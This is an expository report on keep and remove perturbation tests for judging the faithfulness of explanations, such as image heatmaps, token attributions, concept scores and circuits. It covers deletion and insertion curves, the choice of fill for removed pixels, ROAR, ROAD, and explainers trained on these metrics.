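# Keep and remove perturbations for testing explanations of images, text, concepts and circuits

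## What the keep test and the remove test do

A neural network computes its output from an input using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular output by reading them. Explanation methods try to identify which parts of the input, or of the model, mattered most to a trained model's output. Keep and remove perturbations test these explanations. In a keep test, the experimenter keeps only the parts the explanation marks as important, neutralises the rest, and checks whether the output stays close to the original. In a remove test, the experimenter neutralises only the parts marked as important and checks whether the output changes.

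This report covers four kinds of explanation. Explanations of image classifiers are usually heatmaps, which give each pixel an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Text explanations give attributions to words or to tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Concept explanations score properties that people have names for, such as "striped". Each concept corresponds to a direction or component in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task.

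All four can be tested because they imply something about how the model would behave under other conditions. If a heatmap highlights a dog's face, covering the face ought to matter more than covering the lawn. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies this principle to models that take images and text together, holding that a faithful account of how a model uses its inputs should predict what happens when one of them is withheld or supplied. Faithfulness here means how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of how sensible it looks. A heatmap over the cloudy part of a lung X-ray looks sensible to a radiologist even if the model based its diagnosis on the word "cough" in the notes.

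### Agarwal's definitions

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, gives a general statement of the two tests. It covers models with several modalities, meaning several kinds of input, such as an image and a text. Write the full input as x = (x₁, …, x_M) and the model as f. For each modality m, an explanation method produces an explanation E_m(x), and two procedures turn that explanation into an altered input:

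Keep_m(E_m(x), x_m) returns x_m with only the important features left in it.

Remove_m(E_m(x), x_m) returns x_m with exactly those features taken out.

Agarwal calls these procedures perturbation constructors. The experimenter puts the altered x_m back among the other modalities, which stay intact, and so gets two complete inputs, x_keep and x_remove. The explanation passes the keep test if

|f(x) − f(x_keep)| ≤ ε_keep,

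where ε_keep is a small tolerance, and it passes the remove test if

|f(x) − f(x_remove)| ≥ ε_remove,

where ε_remove is a threshold for what counts as a real change. Passing the keep test shows that the marked features suffice for the output. Passing the remove test shows that the output needs them.

Agarwal's definitions leave the experimenter to choose both values of ε. He also allows outputs that are texts or images. Since one text can't be subtracted from another, the experimenter first has to choose a number to represent the output, such as the probability of the original answer. The definitions use the absolute difference, so a large rise also counts as a change, although Agarwal describes the output as degrading.

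Agarwal also leaves the constructors open, saying that each modality and each explanation method needs its own. His three examples are masking pixels or tokens with low attribution, retaining only the top-activated concepts, and zeroing the circuit activations that are not critical. All three are Keep constructors, since each neutralises what the explanation marks as unimportant. The Remove constructors instead neutralise what it marks as important.

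| Explanation | Keep | Remove | Where the change happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions over pixels | Mask the low-attribution pixels | Mask the high-attribution pixels | In the input |
| Attributions over words | Mask the low-attribution tokens | Mask the high-attribution tokens | In the input |
| Concept scores | Retain only the top-activated concepts | Zero the top-activated concepts and leave the others | Inside the model |
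| Circuit | Zero the activations outside the circuit | Zero the activations inside the circuit | Inside the model |

The last column shows a mismatch in the formal definition. Agarwal's Keep and Remove each return an element of the input space, such as an image for an image or a text for a text. That suits attributions, but generally no photograph equals "this photograph with the concept *striped* switched off". To switch a concept off, the experimenter feeds in the original photograph and overwrites some activations while the model is running. This changes the forward pass, the chain of computations from input to output, so the result is an altered model f′ run on the original x. Agarwal introduces his signature only for feature attributions, and a looser formula just before it uses f′(x), the output after someone has masked or zeroed irrelevant inputs, concept activations or circuits. The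 looser formula is the appropriate one for concepts and circuits.

One of his illustrations changes the forward pass of the language model Gemma-2-2b. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 42%. When experimenters multiply the activation of an internal node labelled "capital" by −2, with the prompt unchanged, the top answer becomes "Texas", at 28%. This resembles a remove test, but multiplying by −2 pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of only taking away the node's contribution, as multiplying by zero would. The shift is therefore weaker evidence that the model needs the node.

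### Why an explanation can pass one test and fail the other

Two toy models show how much the keep and remove tests can disagree. Each model has two input features, a and b, both equal to 0.9, and removing a feature sets it to 0. One model outputs the larger value, max(a, b), and the other outputs the smaller, min(a, b), so both output 0.9 on the original input. The explanation being tested is feature a alone.

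| Model | Keep only a: (0.9, 0) | Remove only a: (0, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0.9, so "a" passes | 0.9, so "a" fails |
| min(a, b) | 0, so "a" fails | 0, so "a" passes |

In the max model, either feature is enough by itself, so neither is necessary. In the min model, both features are necessary and neither is enough by itself. The explanation "a" is equally incomplete for both models, but a researcher who ran only the keep test would accept it for max and reject it for min. Running only the remove test would lead to the opposite conclusions.

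The words "sufficient" and "necessary" can hide this, because in logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not carry over to causes. That x is a necessary cause of y does not imply that x or y is a sufficient cause of anything. The paper uses two probabilities from the literature on causation. The probability that x is a necessary cause of y is the chance that, in cases where both occurred, y would have been absent without x. The probability that x is a sufficient cause of y is the chance that, in cases where neither occurred, introducing x would have produced y. Because the two probabilities start from different cases, a high value for one does not set a minimum for the other.

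Circuit researchers know the toy models as gates. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a component C that fires if either A or B fires (an OR gate) or only if both do (an AND gate). They run the model on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then copy activations from one run into the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run acts as a remove test. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour at an AND gate but not at an OR gate, where B still carries the clean signal. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and restoring A alone is enough at an OR gate but not at an AND gate. OR gates occur in trained models, for instance where a backup component takes over from a disabled one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incomplete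 circuits to OR gates, because standard discovery methods often detect only part of one, and proposes combining both directions of copying.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines a practical example of a max model, a classifier that detects haemorrhages in brain CT scans. In the scans the paper shows, the small region that sufficed for the classifier's output covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them. The necessary region covered at least part of every haemorrhage. A doctor who saw only the sufficient region could conclude that the model had missed the other haemorrhages, when in fact one was enough for a positive result.

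That paper also sets a stricter standard for necessity than Agarwal does. Removing a necessary set must bring the output close to the model's baseline, which is its average output when all features come from a reference distribution. Agarwal's condition only requires the output to move far enough from its original value. The baseline, and therefore the output after removal, need not be near zero. In one scan, masking every haemorrhage left the classifier's output at about 0.64, which is also its output on the average image.

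*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, closer to the min model, in a test of explanations of a sentiment model on 728 utterances. The explanations did well on the remove test, since deleting the top-ranked positions lowered the probability of the predicted class much faster than deleting random ones (the area under the curve was 0.137 against 0.024). They did badly on the keep test for sentiment intensity, because the predicted intensity changed slightly more when only the top-ranked positions were kept than when random ones were (0.1796 against 0.1659). The keep test was ambiguous for the probability of the predicted class, which rose on average. A rise counts as a deviation under Agarwal's absolute difference, but as a success if only losses matter.

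### An image and a caption with the same evidence

With the max model, the remove test in Agarwal's several-input form can reject a correct explanation. Suppose a model estimates whether a post is about a dog. The photograph shows a dog (a = 0.9), the caption mentions one (b = 0.9), and the model outputs the larger value. An explanation of the image marks exactly the dog's pixels. The experimenter erases those pixels and leaves the caption intact. The output stays at 0.9, so the explanation fails the test.

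With the dog's pixels kept and the caption intact, the output is 0.9, so the explanation passes the keep test. But the output would also be 0.9 if the explanation had marked a patch of sky, because the caption alone is enough to produce it. Any explanation of the image would pass the keep test and fail the remove test here, so neither result shows whether the dog's pixels are the right ones. The experimenter has to neutralise the caption as well, so that keeping the dog gives 0.9 and keeping the sky gives 0.

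Agarwal's separate measure of how much a model relies on a modality has the same weakness. It replaces one whole modality with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, and records the change in output. In this example, blanking either the image or the caption alone changes nothing, even though blanking both would take the output from 0.9 to 0. Agarwal treats a change near zero as a sign that the model did not use the image, but this is safe only if no other modality carries the same evidence.

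With min instead of max, leaving the caption intact changes the verdict in the other direction. Keeping the dog's pixels now gives min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9 and erasing them gives 0, so the image explanation passes both tests. In the table above, "a" failed the keep test under min because the experimenter had neutralised b. The verdict can therefore depend on whether "the rest" includes the other modalities, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing whether it does.

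### Why the size of the explanation must be fixed

Agarwal's two conditions don't limit how much of the input an explanation may mark, so an uninformative explanation can meet both. If an explanation marks the entire input, then x_keep = x, the difference is exactly 0, and the explanation passes the keep test at any tolerance. With a single modality, it will usually pass the remove test too, because an empty input rarely yields the same output as a full one.

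*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this. The paper calls an explanation deletion sufficient if deleting features outside it doesn't change the prediction. Most keep tests in practice are based on this requirement. An explanation that includes the whole input always meets it, for any classifier, because nothing is left to delete.

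They also show that a small explanation can be just as uninformative as one that keeps everything. Some classes are closed under deletion, meaning that removing parts of a member always leaves another member. Graphs without cycles are an example, since deleting nodes or connections never creates a cycle. For an input in such a class, every explanation is deletion sufficient, even a single node or the empty explanation. Limiting the size of explanations rules out keeping everything, but it doesn't rule out these small explanations. Comparing them with random selections of the same size reveals the problem, because the random selections also pass.

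A keep test by deletion also covers only the input at hand. Weinbauer and colleagues contrast it with a stronger notion of sufficiency, which requires every input containing the explanation to receive the same label. For example, the word "great" can preserve a positive prediction for the sentence it came from, but "not great" contains it and is negative. In SST-2, a dataset of phrases with sentiment labels, the researchers found that 21% of the entries also appear inside an entry with another label, partly because the dataset includes fragments of its own sentences. For those entries, even the complete phrase is not sufficient in the stronger sense.

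Researchers limit the size of an explanation in several ways. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wagner, Köhler and colleagues define an explanation by preservation as the smallest region that must be kept to preserve the output, and an explanation by deletion as the smallest region that must be deleted to change it. They found that deletion generally needed fewer pixels than preservation, so a size limit that is large enough for a remove test may be too small for a keep test. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* instead caps the number of features and searches for the set with the lowest weighted sum of the shortfalls in sufficiency and necessity.

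Relying on that sum alone can hide the difference between two models that work in opposite ways. In the toy models, with a cap of one feature and equal weights, "a" scores 0.45 under both max and min, but the score comes entirely from the necessity error under max and entirely from the sufficiency error under min. Reporting the two errors separately shows the difference.

### The choices behind every test

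Both tests require choosing what to remove, what to replace it with, how much to remove, and how to score the output. For images, the unit removed may be a pixel or a larger patch. For circuits, it may be a layer's whole output, one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions), or a single neuron.

Wagner and colleagues note that removing information from an image requires putting something else in its place. Common substitutes include a constant colour, a blurred copy, random noise and content from a generative model. They chose a constant that appears as grey, partly because they found the resulting pictures the most pleasing. The options inside a model are similar. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that overwrite activations with zeros, with their average over a dataset, or with their value on another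 input. It also cites the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from any activations it could produce.

That argument concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs or activations unlike those that occurred in training, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it. The model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use. If the output drops after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar hole, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a retraining benchmark called ROAR with showing that deletion scores mix the two effects. For photographs, the choice of what fills the hole can even change which explanation method scores best.

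Realistic replacements can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* illustrates this with a classifier that detects smiles, for which the sufficient region was the smiling mouth. When the researchers removed the mouth and had a generative model fill the gap from the rest of the face, the model kept drawing a smile, presumably guided by the still-visible dimples and eyes. Half of the generated faces came out without a smile only after the researchers removed a larger region that included those features. A grey patch over the mouth would have looked less natural but would not have restored the smile.

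Research on text calls the remove test comprehensiveness and the keep test sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain, so a low sufficiency score is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among several inequivalent ways researchers have measured faithfulness.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the keep test and the remove test can rank explanations in opposite orders, even when the model, input, replacement value and explanation size are fixed. In its example, the input has four features, each explanation marks two of them, and the replacement value is 0. The model's score on the full input is 20.

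| Features marked | Score with only these kept | Score with only these removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

Features 2 and 3 are the best explanation under the keep test because they preserve the most of the score, while the remove test favors features 3 and 4 because removing them lowers it the most. A third criterion, infidelity, compares the attribution values with the score changes they are meant to predict. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so an attribution with those values has no error. Its top two features are 1 and 2, the pair that both the keep test and the remove test rank last.

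Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results across comparisons. They rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and argue that the disagreement is mostly not measurement error. Marking a set of features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support the output, and each reading calls for a different test. Better measurement cannot decide between the readings, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

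Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, which states the principal reasons. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency and credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. A remove test on single factors would rank the pair first, which is useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix or which entry to check for errors. The same test would not help that applicant where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty,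 because correcting one leaves the penalty in place and the test would therefore attribute none of it to either factor.

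## Removing pixels from ImageNet photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and most tests of heatmaps use classifiers trained on its 1,000 standard classes. The experimenter usually removes or keeps increasing shares of the pixels and plots the classifier's output as a curve, which avoids having to choose one size for the explanation. The experimenter must still choose what to put in place of the removed pixels.

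### How the two curves work

Pixel flipping, an early version of the test, changed pixels in order of attribution and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the two metrics now in common use. They argued that comparing heatmaps with boxes people had drawn around the object, a common practice at the time, cannot show whether a region caused the model's decision. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, its heatmap should highlight the water, but comparison with a human-drawn box would count that as an error.

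The deletion procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and note the target class, usually the one with the highest probability.
2. Rank all pixels by attribution, from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the first batch of pixels with a chosen fill, such as black, then run the classifier again and record the probability of the target class.
4. Repeat with the next batch until nothing of the photograph remains.
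5. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels replaced and take the area under the curve.

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, from highest attribution to lowest.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the procedure compactly. Let I be the photograph, I₀ the fill image, and M_k a mask that equals 1 at the k highest-ranked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The altered images are

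deletion: I · (1 − M_k) + I₀ · M_k

insertion: I · M_k + I₀ · (1 − M_k)

and each score is the average probability of the target class over k = 1, …, N, where N is the number of pixels. A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Deletion is therefore a series of remove tests, and insertion is a series of keep tests.

Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9, and the experimenter replaces the pixels in four equal batches. With one heatmap, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a deletion score of 0.15. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, which gives 0.44. Both end at 0.05 because the fill then covers the whole image. The scores differ because the probability drops earlier with the first heatmap.

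The scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked by attribution. Two heatmaps with the same ranking get the same scores, even if one gives the goldfish's eye a hundred times the attribution of its tail and the other gives it only slightly more.

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so replacing them one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the classifier. Replacing them in batches makes the test practical. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), studies usually continue through the whole image, but some stop early and score only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

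*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports a "pixel deletion" score for which higher is better, because the least relevant pixels are removed first. An image that has lost its least relevant 90% of pixels is the same as one that has regained its most relevant 10%, so the score is a keep test, equivalent to running insertion backwards. Despite the shared name, it is the opposite of the deletion test in *RISE*, which removes the most relevant pixels first, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

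### What researchers put in the gaps

A standard image classifier needs a number at every position, so the experimenter has to fill in the removed pixels. A vision transformer reads an image as a sequence of patches, so the experimenter can drop patches from the sequence instead of filling them. The usual fills fall into six families.

| Family | What replaces the removed pixels |
|---|---|
| Constant | One colour, such as black, grey, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the photograph |
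| Noise | Random values from a uniform or normal distribution |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the photograph, often an average over nearby pixels |
| Shuffling | Pixels from elsewhere in the photograph, or from close by |
| Spectral | A version of the photograph with part of its Fourier transform scrambled, that is, its description as a sum of wave patterns |
| Inpainting | Content that a generative model or an interpolation rule derives from the surrounding pixels |

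Setting removed pixels to zero makes them black on an input scale from 0 to 1, but medium grey on a scale from −1 to 1.

Papers from 2026 still fill removed pixels in different ways. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over a black image, a uniform grey image and a blurred copy of the photograph. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a local average whose window is about a tenth of the image's width, or 23 pixels for a 224-pixel image, and a Gaussian blur for a second metric. Trędowicz and colleagues start insertion from grey, fill removed pixels with the channel mean in their "pixel deletion" test, and use an interpolation rule in a third test.

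These choices change the scores considerably. Schinagl and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, on a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. For the same heatmaps and classifier, the deletion score was 0.156 with a black fill, 0.175 with grey and 0.227 with blur. Papers also scale the curve differently. Schinagl and colleagues use the plain probability, while Martino and Tschiatschek rescale it so that the fully blurred image counts as 0 and the original as 1. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Rankings within one paper would still be reliable if every fill put the methods in the same order.

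### Rankings that change with the fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ranking of attribution methods stays the same when the fill for removed pixels changes. They applied more than 15 methods to a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on over 2,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the methods by deletion score for each fill, using fills from the constant, noise, shuffling and spectral families. The ranking depended so strongly on the fill that, in their view, a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

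They also compared insertion scores across 11 fills, using 14,000 explanations, and the order of the methods was much more stable than with deletion. On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion was somewhat less stable.

A method can benefit when it uses an operation similar to the one that fills in the removed pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others. One of these, BlurIG, calculates attributions by following the model's response as the photograph becomes blurrier. BlurIG had the best insertion and deletion scores of the ten. On Inception-v3, for instance, it scored 0.758 for insertion and 0.174 for deletion, against 0.709 and 0.240 for their main method. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may owe part of its lead to their use of blur as the fill. They did not repeat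 the comparison with another fill, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

Rankings don't always change with the fill. Schinagl and colleagues scored ten entries on ViT-B/16, including two versions of their own method, separately with black, grey and blur. The deletion order was the same for grey and blur, and differed for black only in that two methods in the middle swapped places. The insertion order also changed by only one swap.

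The two findings are compatible. Picard and colleagues compared a different set of methods and used many more fills, including noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spectra, which disturb a photograph in ways that black, grey and blur do not. A ranking that holds under three mild fills may still change under others, but the comparison on ViT-B/16 shows that large gaps between methods can persist when the fill changes. Grad-CAM came last on both scores under all three fills, and its deletion scores were at least 40% higher than those of the next-worst method.

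### Why insertion looks more stable

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's stability is a misleading reason to prefer it, because much of the insertion score comes from images unlike anything in the training data. For each altered image, they measured the distance from the network's internal activations to its activations on the nearest training image. A large distance indicates an out-of-distribution input.

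They report that 80% of the insertion score arises on out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score arises on images that are mostly in distribution. They chose 80% as a cut-off, marked the steps over which each curve accumulates that share of its area, and then looked at the distances in those steps. The finding is where those steps lie, and the 80% is not a measured rate of out-of-distribution images.

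The difference arises because the two curves start from different images. Deletion starts with the intact photograph, where the probability of the target class is highest, so most of the area under its curve comes from nearly complete images. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill. According to Picard and colleagues, the methods that do best on insertion are those that make the image resemble familiar images in the fewest steps. If the same methods do this quickly whatever the fill, their ranking stays the same, but it reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images as well as which pixels it used in the original.

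Earlier work had raised the same concern. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores, and that the early insertion images are close to the fill image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion for this reason. It also finds that deletion scores improve when the heatmap is sharper, while insertion scores improve when it is more spread out, because this restores useful secondary evidence along with the main object.

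Both papers propose an attribution method that does worse on insertion than the one from *RISE*, so neither is a neutral source. In four sets of insertion results on 2,000 ImageNet images, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* reports scores between 0.439 and 0.546 for the *RISE* method and between 0.309 and 0.370 for its own main method. The argument about distance from the original image doesn't depend on who makes it, but deletion has its own weakness because it is sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels.

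### Two pixels and a linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the fill matters even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results. For example, two pixels with values x = (0.1, 1) and weights w = (3, 1) give an output of 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.3.

Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1.0, so the second pixel looks more important. If the experimenter instead adds random noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the first pixel looks more important. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to the first pixel changes the output by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 on average, while adding it to the second changes the output by 0.5.

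| Perturbation | Average change, pixel 1 | Average change, pixel 2 | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | −0.3 | −1.0 | Pixel 2 |
| Add uniform noise | +1.5 | +0.5 | Pixel 1 |
| Replace with uniform noise | +1.2 | −0.5 | Pixel 1 |

The last row matters because the paper's proof adds noise to the existing pixel values, whereas the noise fills used in the experiments replace those values. In this example, the order is the same either way.

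Zeroing a pixel measures its contribution, which is its value times its weight, while adding noise measures sensitivity, which depends only on the weight. Attribution methods differ in the same way. For a linear model, Saliency returns the weights, (3, 1), and so does SmoothGrad, which averages Saliency over noisy copies of the input. Gradient-Input and Occlusion return the contributions, (0.3, 1.0), and Integrated Gradients and RISE rank the pixels in the same order. Picard and colleagues conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal when the perturbation adds noise, and the other four when it sets pixels to zero.

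Their conclusion about noise holds for the size of the change but not for the deletion score as they define it. That score is the area under the output curve, and lower is better. Adding noise to pixels with positive weights raises the output, so disturbing the pixel with the smallest weight first keeps the area low. In the example this is pixel 2, which also comes first when zeroing, so the order doesn't reverse. The appendix leaves out a minus sign. It writes the loss caused by zeroing as a gain, then applies the same ordering rule to noise, which does cause a gain.

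Correcting the sign still leaves the result dependent on the fill. With x = (1, 1) and the same weights, zeroing puts pixel 1 first, because zeroing pixel 1 takes away 3 and zeroing pixel 2 takes away only 1. Added noise still puts pixel 2 first, but Saliency now gives the worst possible order under noise instead of the best. Under Agarwal's absolute difference, the rise of 1.5 from disturbing pixel 1 is strong evidence that pixel 1 matters, but under a deletion curve it counts against the explanation that ranked pixel 1 first.

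### Removing evidence without producing strange images

Even if no fill is neutral, some may be better than others. Picard and colleagues required a fill to remove the information in the region it covers and to keep the resulting image close to the network's training images. They measured removal by the average size of the network's raw class scores as the fill covered more of the image, with lower scores meaning that less evidence remained. They measured closeness by the distance to the nearest training image.

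None of the existing fills did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. The fills that removed more information pushed the images further from that data, so a fill strong enough to remove the evidence is also likely to confuse the network.

Images that look empty to a person can also contain evidence for the network. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50V2 images made entirely of fill, it often predicted a class with high confidence. A deletion curve that ends on such an image therefore ends with evidence still present, and an insertion curve that starts from one starts with evidence for something else.

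Generative inpainting gives the most natural-looking results, but it can restore the evidence that deletion removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct heatmap marks the snow, so deletion removes the snow first, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The probability of "husky" stays high, and the correct heatmap gets a bad score. A heatmap that wrongly marked the dog would score no better, because the generative model would replace the dog with snow. In another of their examples, inpainting a random selection of pixels and a structured selection produced such similar images that the two explanations would get nearly the same deletion score.

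They therefore propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. They search for an image that produces zero activations in the network's penultimate layer, so that only the fixed offsets of the final layer contribute to the class scores. To keep the image from degenerating into noise, they fix the strength of each wave pattern in its Fourier transform at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns line up. In symbols, they look for phases φ that minimise

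‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}))‖²,

where r holds the fixed strengths, F⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its penultimate layer. The nine networks they tried produced very different images, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

On a plot of the two measures, the new fill removes more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues give no number for the gain. Part of the gain follows from how the fill is made. An image optimised to bring the penultimate layer's activations to zero will have low class scores, which is how they measure removal. They point out that zero activations also limit the distance to the nearest training image. Doing well on both measures doesn't show that the fill ranks explanations more correctly.

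The search is not guaranteed to find the best image, as the paper acknowledges. It also optimises the completely filled image, whereas most of a deletion curve comes from mixtures of fill and photograph, which still have unnatural seams. A comparison between two networks would use a different fill for each, so the fill could cause a difference in their scores.

### Retraining, interpolation and combined scores

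Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to repair the test without searching for a perfect fill. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network has seen the fill throughout training, the drop can't be due to unfamiliar patches of grey.

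However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose the earlier model that outputs the larger of two features relied on only one of them. After the experimenter removes that feature, a retrained network can learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, even though the explanation was right about the original. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information that a network cannot get elsewhere, so its results depend on the dataset as much as on the model. It also requires a new training run for every method and every share of pixels removed.

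Even with retraining, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class, since a grey hole in the outline of a dog is still recognisable as a dog. ROAD, by Rong and colleagues, makes the outline less visible with noisy linear imputation, which sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. The test needs no retraining, but the fill still comes from the surrounding photograph. If the marked region is part of a blue sky, interpolation will restore a blue sky, so the objection to inpainting still applies in a weaker form.

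Trędowicz and colleagues tested the same ViT-B/16 heatmaps with both a constant fill and ROAD, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably. LeGrad, which uses gradients of the transformer's attention maps, ranked fourth of ten in their constant-fill test, "pixel deletion", with a score of 56.4. It fell to eighth under ROAD, where they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest by noisy interpolation. The target class then had an average probability of 26.0%. A method listed as A-LRP rose from seventh to third, with 54.8 on both measures. The difference in fill can't explain all of these changes, because the first score covers a whole curve and the second only a single point on it.

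Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six attribution methods depended on how the removed pixels were filled. They proposed combining the two removal orders in the Symmetric Relevance Gain, which is the score for removing the least important pixels first minus the score for removing the most important first. In the terms used above, this is insertion minus deletion. In their tests, the combined score gave more consistent rankings than either score alone.

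Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 fills, again using 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as its parts. They attribute the disagreement to the choice of fills. The earlier tests used only gentler fills, which keep images familiar but remove little information, and the rankings diverged once Picard and colleagues included stronger ones. The stability that Blücher and colleagues found may therefore hold only among similar fills.

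The combined score remains popular. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, report insertion minus deletion as a measure of faithfulness. Like the weighted sum of sufficiency and necessity errors, this score doesn't show which of the two tests a method did well on. Without further adjustment to individual photographs, their method has a combined score of 0.473 on ViT-B/16, and a competitor called TIS has 0.496. These scores don't show that their method is slightly better on deletion (0.138 against 0.142) and TIS is clearly better on insertion (0.638 against 0.611).

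### Training an explainer on the scores

The two curves define what counts as a good heatmap, so a researcher can train a network to do well on them. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* used the metrics as a training objective in 2023. Schinagl and colleagues later trained a separate network, the explainer, which produces a heatmap from a photograph and a class in a single pass.

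The ranking step is an obstacle to training, which adjusts a network through small changes. A small change in attribution either leaves the ranking as it was or abruptly swaps two pixels. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for how strongly each region belongs to each rank. This gives soft masks that partly cover a region, so the scores change smoothly. The explainer learns to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score.

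After three further training steps on each test photograph, the method had a deletion score of 0.122 and an insertion score of 0.649 on ViT-B/16, the best of all the methods compared, though it was trained on these metrics. Without the extra steps, it took 0.016 seconds per image, against 13.6 seconds for MDA, which optimises the same metrics separately for every photograph.

Deletion and insertion scores are much weaker evidence for an explainer that was trained on them. A low deletion score is a check on the claims of a method designed on other grounds, but for a method trained to achieve one, it mainly shows that the training worked. The explainer could lower its score by finding pixels whose replacement disrupts the classifier's prediction, whether or not the classifier relied on them in the intact photograph. Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels would let the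 explainer exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier's architecture, so they train on larger regions of varying size and penalise isolated peaks. They also describe deletion and insertion as proxies that are sensitive to the fill.

Tuning a method on the images used to evaluate it can somewhat weaken the evidence from that evaluation. Martino and Tschiatschek chose their method's settings partly by its insertion and deletion scores on a subset of their evaluation images. They therefore describe their results as benchmark comparisons, not as a held-out test of those settings.

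To make the evaluation more independent of training, Schinagl and colleagues used two metrics that played no part in it. On ROAD, their explainer had the highest combined score, 0.555, against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. On MAS, which also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence, it came second to MDA, with 0.471 against 0.497. This is some evidence that the explainer's results don't come only from exploiting one fill. But both metrics still remove pixels in order of attribution and measure the class score, so they share most of the weaknesses of the training objective.

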